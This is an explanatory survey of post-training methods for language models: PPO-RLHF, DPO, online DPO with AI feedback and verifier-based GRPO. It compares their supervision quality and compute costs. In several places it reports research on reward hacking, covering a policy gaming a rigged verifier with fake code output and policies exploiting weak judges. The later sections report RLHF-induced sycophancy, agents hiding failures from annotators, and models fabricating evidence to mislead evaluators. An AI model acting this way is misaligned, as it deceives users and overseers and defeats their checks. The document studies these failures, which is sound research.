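# PPO-RLHF, DPO, online DPO with AI feedback, and verified feedback: how reliable the supervision is and how much compute it takes

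## The four methods and the three choices that separate them

Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue text from a very large corpus, but not which of the possible continuations a user would want. Developers address that in post-training, partly by collecting judgements of the model's responses and training it to make the better kinds of response more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. It should not drift too far from the reference model, which is a frozen copy made at the start of post-training. The annotator is whatever judges the responses, and can be a person, another language model or a program.

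Four methods of training a language model on feedback are common. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the policy on that model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO with AI feedback applies the DPO update to pairs of new responses from the policy, after a language model picks the better response in each pair. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores responses with a verifier, an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite.

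### One prompt, two responses

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One response to this problem works through the sum in steps and reaches the correct answer, 79.637. Another imitates a Python session, including an output block, but no interpreter ran and its answer, −33.0534, is arbitrary.

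In PPO-RLHF, a person compares two responses to a prompt and picks the first. The reward model trains on a dataset of such comparisons, including this one, until it tends to score responses like the first above responses like the second. The policy then trains on a new response instead of the original two. It generates the response to the same prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises the response's probability if the score is higher than expected and lowers it if the score is lower.

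Offline DPO starts from the same labelled pair as PPO-RLHF (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*). Each training step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, using the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. The policy generates no responses during training.

In online DPO, the policy generates both responses during training, and a language model then chooses between them. The order of presentation can affect that choice, so the version that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* gives the annotator each pair in both orders and averages the results. After each update, the policy generates two new responses for the next step.

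A verifier extracts the final number from a response, compares it with 79.637 and returns 1 or 0, ignoring the working. The usual update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO in which the policy generates several responses to one prompt. GRPO calculates each response's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a group of just these two responses, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct response gets a weight of +1 and the wrong one −1. If all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

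All four methods can be used for arithmetic, but many prompts have no answer key for verified feedback to check against. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with one such prompt, a question about what to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping the city for the countryside. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a training corpus in which every prompt had a programmatic check. The developers therefore did not use a reward model, whose noise they feared "could dominate the gradient signal".

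### The objective they share

On paper, one formula covers the goal of all four methods:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, r is the reward and π₀ is the reference model. The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. With β = 0.1, the penalty for a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 units of reward.

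*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy produces very different ones. The penalty also keeps responses varied. Without it, the policy could end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

The methods handle this objective differently. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward. DPO uses an exact solution of the formula to train on labelled pairs without computing a separate reward. With a verifier, r is the result of the check, as in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). The paper also shows that adding an estimate of the penalty directly to the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives a biased gradient, so a standard GRPO run does not exactly optimise the formula above.

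β also varies widely in practice. Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO, while *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reports DPO runs at 0.001. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does by default. That paper also reports a test of four positive weights between 0.001 and 0.1, in which policies trained against a weak AI judge and learned to exploit it. According to a stronger judge, none of the four weights changed the exploitation much. The penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not reliably correct a bad reward.

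### Turning comparisons into rewards

The objective needs a number for each response, whereas a comparison yields only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects them. It supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

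Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training fits this curve to the labels by adjusting the scores, which come from the reward model in RLHF and from the policy in DPO, to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of every response to one prompt doesn't change its predictions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, the scores therefore don't show which response is better.

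The model also assumes that a single score per response explains everyone's choices and that annotators disagree only where the scores are close. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted scores will make the two look equally good, though no rater thinks so. The model also cannot exactly fit a preference that never varies, such as 79.637 over −33.0534, because only an infinite gap between scores gives a probability of 100%. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a family of offline losses without the single-score assumption. GRPO with a verifier doesn't need it either, because the verifier's 1 or 0 is already a reward.

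### Three choices in each name

Each of the four names bundles a choice of annotator, a choice between fresh and stored responses, and a choice of update rule.

| Method | Who labels | Responses the policy trains on | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-RLHF | People, by way of a reward model | Fresh | PPO |
| Offline DPO | Usually people, ahead of training | Stored | DPO |
| Online DPO with AI feedback | A language model | Fresh | DPO |
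| Verified feedback | A verifier | Fresh | Usually GRPO |

These are conventions that developers often break. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, divides training methods in much the same way, by data source, reward function and algorithm. Its experiments don't match the table, because they used DPO on pairs labelled by an answer check and GRPO with a learned reward model.

The annotator is the easiest part to swap. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons, on votes from a question-and-answer website, and on judgements by other language models. The method's name may stay the same after the swap. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe whose last stage is called RLHF but uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels.

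The DPO update is just as flexible. According to the 2024 survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, running it online requires an evaluator that can judge new responses as they appear. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of evaluator with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On everyday user requests, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest and lowest became the preference pair. On mathematics, a verifier marked responses right or wrong, and the pair consisted of one randomly chosen response of each kind. Prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong were skipped in that step. The team also ran GRPO on both tasks. Switching from DPO to GRPO made much less difference than switching from stored to fresh responses, which is a good reason to consider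 these choices separately when comparing methods.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* isolates the update rule in a similar way, on programming problems. One of its baselines trains DPO on pairs of programs in which the preferred program passes every test the other passes and at least one more. The GRPO runs used for comparison had the same prompts, tests and budget for generating responses.

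The choices constrain each other somewhat. DPO can train on responses from any source. PPO can use slightly old responses because it reweights them, within limits, by how much their probability has changed since the policy generated them. Lanchantin and colleagues trained GRPO only on newly generated responses, because using it on older ones lacks a comparable justification. The form of the label also matters, because scores can be converted directly into pairs, but converting pairs into scores requires fitting a model such as Bradley-Terry to many of them.

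### Fresh and stored responses

Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the responses and off-policy when anything else did, including an earlier version of the same policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish this from whether training is online, meaning data collection continues during training, or offline, meaning it stopped beforehand. Online training is usually on-policy, and offline training is usually off-policy. But if a developer keeps collecting responses and also replays some from last week's policy, the training is online and partly off-policy. Guo and colleagues define online learning more strictly, requiring both fresh responses and immediate feedback on them.

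The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so stored response pairs from the reference model are on-policy at the first step. Each update then moves the policy further from the model that generated them. Responses from a different model are off-policy from the start. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigned clearly lower probability to text from Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own.

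Freshness also comes in degrees. Every s steps, Lanchantin and colleagues copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when s is 1 and offline when the weights are never copied. They also tried intermediate values of 5, 10 and 100.

The table simplifies PPO-RLHF, which uses both fresh and stored responses. The policy trains on fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on stored ones. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those people compared. Having people judge fresh responses throughout training would avoid this problem, but Guo and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) explores the idea using a simulator instead of people, and lets the policy change after every 64 choices.

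### Supervision quality and compute

Supervision quality means how accurately the annotator judges the policy's current outputs and what kinds of errors it makes. A verifier's accuracy is measured by its false positive rate (the share of wrong responses it accepts) and its false negative rate (the share of correct responses it rejects). Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the sum of these rates. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the response has J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites measurements on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J was about 0.50.

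For preference pairs, the corresponding figure is the flip rate, the probability that a label is reversed. At 50%, the labels carry no information. Flips are hard to count on open-ended prompts because there is no answer key. Guo and colleagues report that their AI annotator, PaLM 2-L, agreed with human labels on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. Some of the disagreements must be human mistakes, but the percentage does not separate these from the model's mistakes.

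The supervision's accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead, because the policy's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's.

The kind of error matters at least as much as the rate. Random errors don't depend on what the response looks like, so the policy cannot learn to cause them. An exploitable error is a wrong acceptance triggered by something the policy can learn to produce. The fake Python session came from a run with such an error, in which Egashira and colleagues had rigged the verifier to accept any response containing the word "python". The policy began writing code-like text with arbitrary outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Moderate random errors in the same experiments mostly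 slowed learning. Egashira and colleagues stress that a collapse like this can begin from a very low false-positive rate, so the initial rate is a poor predictor of how training will go.

These methods use compute for generating responses, scoring them with a reward model, AI annotator or verifier, and updating models. Updating includes training the policy and any other model the method needs, such as the reward model or PPO's value model, which predicts the expected reward. Offline DPO on a public dataset uses almost all of its compute for updating. If a team samples its own pairs instead, it also uses compute to generate responses, but only once, before training.

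The effort of collecting labels is separate from training compute. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labelled data, and PPO still needed more compute because it generated and scored its own responses. Labels can also be the larger obstacle. Guo and colleagues saw a model's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 steps, which took some 256,000 samples, far more than any individual user could supply. An AI annotator replaces that human labelling with compute spent on scoring. For a verifier, someone has to write the answer key or the tests in advance, but one reference answer can then be used to check every response the policy generates to that problem.

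## How much compute each method uses

The compute needed to train a language model depends mainly on its number of parameters, N, and on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. Reading or generating one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N, with 2N for the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and 4N for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same approximations to estimate the compute for its reinforcement learning runs. These approximations leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

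If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. For example, Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Operations per prompt

Suppose that every response is T tokens long, and ignore the tokens in the prompt.

DPO trains the policy on both responses in a pair, which takes 2 × 6NT = 12NT. Computing the baseline probabilities for both responses with the reference model adds 4NT, for a total of 16NT.

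Online DPO first has to generate the two responses, which takes another 4NT and brings the total to 20NT before counting the annotator. An annotator with M parameters processes 2T tokens for each comparison. Judging the pair in both orders, as Guo and colleagues do, doubles the annotator's compute to 8MT. The total is then 28NT if the annotator is the same size as the policy and 100NT if it is ten times as large.

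This estimate for PPO assumes one response per prompt, one training pass, and a policy, reference model, reward model and value model with N parameters each. Over T tokens, generating the response takes 2NT FLOPs, and running the other three models on it takes 6NT. Training the policy and the value model takes 12NT, so the total is 20NT.

GRPO has no value model, and a verifier replaces the reward model. Each response takes 2NT to generate, 2NT for the reference model's forward pass and 6NT to train on. A group of eight responses therefore takes 80NT, plus the compute to run the verifier. Without a KL penalty, GRPO doesn't need a reference model, and the 80NT falls to 64NT.

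| Method | Generating | Reading and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0 | 4NT | 12NT | 16NT |
| PPO, one response | 2NT | 6NT | 12NT | 20NT |
| Online DPO, equal-sized annotator | 4NT | 12NT | 12NT | 28NT |
| GRPO, eight responses | 16NT | 16NT + verifier | 48NT | 80NT + verifier |
| Online DPO, annotator ten times larger | 4NT | 84NT | 12NT | 100NT |

GRPO's total is high because it uses eight responses. Per response it costs 10NT, half as much as PPO.

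For a policy with 8 billion parameters and responses of 1,000 tokens, DPO needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per prompt and GRPO about 6.4 × 10¹⁴. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training). At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, a GPU would process one prompt in about a third of a second with DPO and 1.7 seconds with GRPO. In practice GRPO takes much longer, because GPUs generate text far less efficiently than they train on it.

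### Why generation is slow

During training, the GPU can process all of a response's tokens in parallel because the whole text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory again at every step, along with stored results for the earlier text. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of this loading as the main limit on generation.

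Generation accounts for 20% of GRPO's operations in the table, but measurements show that it takes up much more of the time:

- In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), generation took 49% of each training step for a 32-billion-parameter model. The share rose to 58% with lengthened responses that imitated extended reasoning.
- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%.
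- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.

If generation accounts for 20% of the operations and 70% of the time, each generation operation takes about nine times as long as other operations. Counting each generation operation nine times leaves DPO at 16NT but raises PPO to 36NT, online DPO with an equal-sized annotator to 60NT and GRPO to 208NT. The factor of nine is illustrative, since the measured shares imply factors from about 4 to more than 75.

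Part of the delay comes from a few very long responses. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes one batch from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of the responses finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 123. If the system waits for the whole batch before training, most of its GPUs sit idle for much of that time. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Overlapping generation with training recovers much of this time, but the model then trains on slightly older responses. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.76 and 2.00 times from this overlap.

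### Memory

A method also needs enough GPU memory to hold all its models. As a rule of thumb, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 gigabytes in training and 16 when frozen.

DPO and GRPO each train one model and keep one frozen, which takes 144 gigabytes. PPO trains two and keeps two frozen, which takes 288. Online DPO needs 144 gigabytes plus the annotator, which adds another 160 if it is ten times the policy's size. On GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, DPO would need at least two and PPO at least four. Real runs need more memory because these figures exclude the intermediate results of training and the cached data used during generation. Systems that generate and train on separate GPUs also need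 a second copy of the policy.

To reduce these needs, developers can compute the DPO reference model's probabilities once, save them and unload the model. They can also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) describes DPO runs with LoRA that each fitted on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Zhang and colleagues note that GRPO was attractive partly because it removed the value model.

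Using only some parameters per token saves operations but not memory. Beam performs as many operations per token as a 23-billion-parameter model, but a frozen copy at 2 bytes per parameter would take up about a terabyte of memory.

### Does PPO cost several times as much as DPO?

By operation count alone, PPO needs only 25% more compute than DPO (20NT versus 16NT). DPO nevertheless has a reputation for using much less compute. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit it with better computational efficiency and "substantially reduced complexity".

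Slow generation widens the gap to about 2.3 times, with PPO at 36NT and DPO at 16NT. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of responses before generating the next, and each extra pass adds 12NT because it trains the policy and the value model again. With four passes, PPO takes 56NT in operations, or 3.5 times as much as DPO. Allowing for slow generation raises this to 72NT, or 4.5 times as much. PPO also needs a reward model. Training one of the policy's size takes 12NT for each labelled pair, though a developer can reuse it across many runs.

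These ratios assume that DPO makes one pass over an existing dataset. Each further pass adds at least 12NT. Sampling new pairs for DPO requires generating two responses per prompt, which raises its time-adjusted compute to 52NT. PPO with a single pass and an existing reward model would use less than that, at 36NT. The claim that PPO uses "several times as much" compute as DPO is therefore about right when PPO makes several passes and DPO uses an existing dataset, but not in general.

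*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* reports measured training times for DPO and for GRPO, which it used in place of PPO. DPO took about 32.6 hours on one GPU for three passes through the data. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, roughly five to ten times as much. For groups of eight, the formula gives a GRPO-to-DPO ratio of 5 by operations and 13 after allowing for slow generation. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses and takes 6NT operations for each one, took 11.0 hours. DPO therefore took 3.0 times as long as supervised fine-tuning, close to the 2.7 that the formula predicts.

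### Published training budgets

Total training compute depends on the length of the run as well as the compute per prompt, and runs differ greatly in length. The Olmo 3 team used both DPO and reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A DPO run used 64 GPUs for at most about 18 hours. After the initial release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. This continuation used nearly 100 times as many GPU-hours as the DPO run, which is much larger than any per-prompt ratio between DPO and eight-response GRPO above.

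Reinforcement learning can take more or less compute than supervised fine-tuning. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that it took over six times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning for a 9-billion-parameter search agent. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning took over 20 times as long as reinforcement learning, which ran for only 40 steps in the released model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

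| Source | Stage for comparison | GPU-hours for that stage | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | One DPO run | up to 1,150 | 113,000 |
| *Glasseek* | Supervised fine-tuning | 240 | 1,536 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 763 |
| Khatri and colleagues, on DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining | about 2.7 million | 100,000 |

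The type of GPU differs between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The totals also exclude much of the compute used in development. The hours for the Indic model exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours.

Beam used the most compute of these. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million responses. If every GPU was in use throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or about four GPU-minutes per response. Glasseek's much smaller run works out to about seven GPU-minutes per response. Both models were trained to use tools over many steps, so a response can involve far more text and waiting than an answer to a chat question.

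More updates do not guarantee a better policy. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained a 4.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO to act as a seller. Its score rose by 0.023 after 104 steps at the original learning rate, and by 0.089 after 56 steps at three times that rate. Each setting had only one training run, but the result shows how much a comparison at equal compute can depend on tuning.

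### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with compute in reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

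C is the compute spent, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value the paper fitted for its own recipe, the policy makes 80% of that gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the team's largest run, closely predicted its results up to 100,000. Such forecasts let a developer abandon a weak training recipe early, but they cover performance on new problems of the same kind as the training set. The team looked less closely at how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

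Some changes mainly affected how quickly the policy approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Raising the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. A larger model can also reduce the total compute needed. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute, even though it used more compute per token.

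Compute also depends on the number of responses per prompt. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided the generation budget among problems per batch, responses per problem and number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, the best number of responses per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems it reached 512, and using up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. At 10NT per response, 512 responses take 5,120NT per prompt, 320 times as much as DPO. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 responses per prompt when they held the total batch size fixed. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range and much larger budgets per problem.

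These curves all come from training with a verifier. When the reward comes from a model, more compute can make the policy worse. In the first version of Beam's conversational training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, but a later version kept improving throughout the run.

### Labels paid for once and labels paid for at every step

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, treat scoring as a separate part of the compute budget that competes with model size, generation and updates. Its share depends on whether the labels can be reused.

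A stored preference pair needs only one label, however many times the policy trains on it. If a developer tries four learning rates with offline DPO, all four runs can use the same labels. Four online DPO runs produce different responses, so the annotator has to label four sets of pairs. Developers also need to write an answer key only once, and to collect human comparisons for a reward model only once as long as the reward model remains accurate. The reward model or verifier then has to score every new response, but this can take little compute. A standard reward model processes a response without generating any text, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time this takes negligible.

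More elaborate scoring takes substantial compute. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a small model without an answer key. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer took 0.4 seconds of a 37.7-second training step. A more complex score based on the sampled responses took 19.2 seconds of a 59.1-second step, about a third. In *RLPE* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter policy took five GPUs, two of which only ran a 20-billion-parameter grading model.

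Beam's conversational training needed both AI judgements and regular human labelling. An AI judge compared every new response with a fixed response to the same prompt from another model. The developers kept the presentation order the same within each GRPO group, so that any bias towards the first or second position cancelled out. This took one judgement per response, half as many as judging both orders. Every two weeks, people also compared the latest model's responses with other models' on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair. The developers used these labels to recalibrate the automated judge that tracked the model's progress, and to detect when the policy was earning higher rewards without giving responses that people preferred.

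## PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons

PPO-RLHF collects comparisons from people, then uses a reward model to predict how they would judge each new response. It works well only if people usually choose the better response and the reward model keeps predicting their choices accurately as the policy changes. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

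### Fitting the reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those responses. The fine-tuned model was both the starting policy and the reference model. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference pairs.

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one score instead of next-token probabilities. Its loss on a pair comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

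loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept each prompt's pairs in a single training example. This also saved compute, because the model processed each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in.

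### Updating the policy

The policy then trains on prompts that need no human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them. For each prompt, the policy generates a response, and the reward model scores it as a whole. Each token also receives a KL penalty of β · log( π / π₀ ), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that token.

A single score for a long response does not show which tokens helped. PPO therefore trains a value model to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. If r_t is the reward at token t (the penalty, plus the reward model's score at the last token) and V_t is the prediction just before that token, then the surprise at that token is

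δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

and the token's advantage is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

If the value model's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after a token and the penalty is negligible, the surprise is +0.3. With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction. Smaller values of λ make the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the value model's accuracy.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, by maximising the average of

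min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. A common value of ε is 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Once its probability passes 0.12, the objective stops rising, so there is no incentive to push it further. For a negative advantage, the incentive ends at 0.08. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of responses, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run.

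InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of the reward model, and both had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. By the operation counts above, using these smaller models with the 175-billion-parameter policy cuts PPO's compute from 20NT to about 10.3NT per response. The team also mixed in updates on pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks.

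Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

### How far annotators agree

The method assumes that annotators can tell what makes a response good, that they judge by the same standard, and that their errors are not systematic. Individual labels can be wrong, because random mistakes average out over many comparisons.

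InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. If every pair had one correct label and annotators erred independently with flip rate f, two of them would agree with probability (1 − f)² + f², so 72.6% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 16%. The reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well as a fellow contractor did, with 72.4% accuracy for contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% for others.

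The estimate of 16% could be too high, because annotators who want different things can disagree without anyone being mistaken. It could also be too low, because annotators who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement often reflects ambiguous questions or differing values. It cites PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which preferences varied with the person and the context.

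Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts, in PRISM and one other dataset, and counted gaps of 15 points or more as inconsistencies. The typical annotator routinely had such gaps. Separating this noise from real differences in values requires several labels per item, which few public datasets have. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) could test its method for weighting annotators on only two datasets.

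### Biases that annotators share

Collecting more labels does not remove an error that most annotators make in the same direction. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Models trained on such data can become sycophantic, affirming a user's belief even when it is false.

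Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the policy moves towards agreement as training begins if responses that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than those that do not. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration considered.

Optimising against the reward model can turn a small annotator bias into a large bias in the policy. Suppose that annotators choose the response that agrees with the user 62% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. The reward model learns to score that response about 0.5 higher. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.1. If the reference model agreed with the user 30% of the time, this policy would agree 98% of the time. Real runs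 usually stop short of the exact optimum, but they move in that direction. The same arithmetic applies to honest differences in taste, so the policy can end up almost always using a style that only 62% of annotators prefer.

### What annotators cannot see

People often judge a response without seeing everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the annotator sees only a log. If the annotator doesn't suspect this, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, so training rewards hiding failures. In a second example, successful installations leave no message by default. A suspicious annotator then rewards a long log showing that the work was done, even though the annotator would rather not read it.

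The paper calls these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. It compares a policy that is optimal by the annotator's judgement but not in reality with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal by that judgement. It proves that the first policy must show at least one of the failures relative to the second if what the annotator sees depends only on what happened. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from an annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so neither noise nor a shortage of data causes the failures. The proof also covers DPO, which learns from the same choices.

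Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar concern with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Their approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the answers:

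| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model learned to make more consistent arguments for wrong answers and to fabricate more convincing evidence. The programming reward was designed to match how evaluators judged programs, typically by writing two or three simple tests for each. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests more often. Models rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs.

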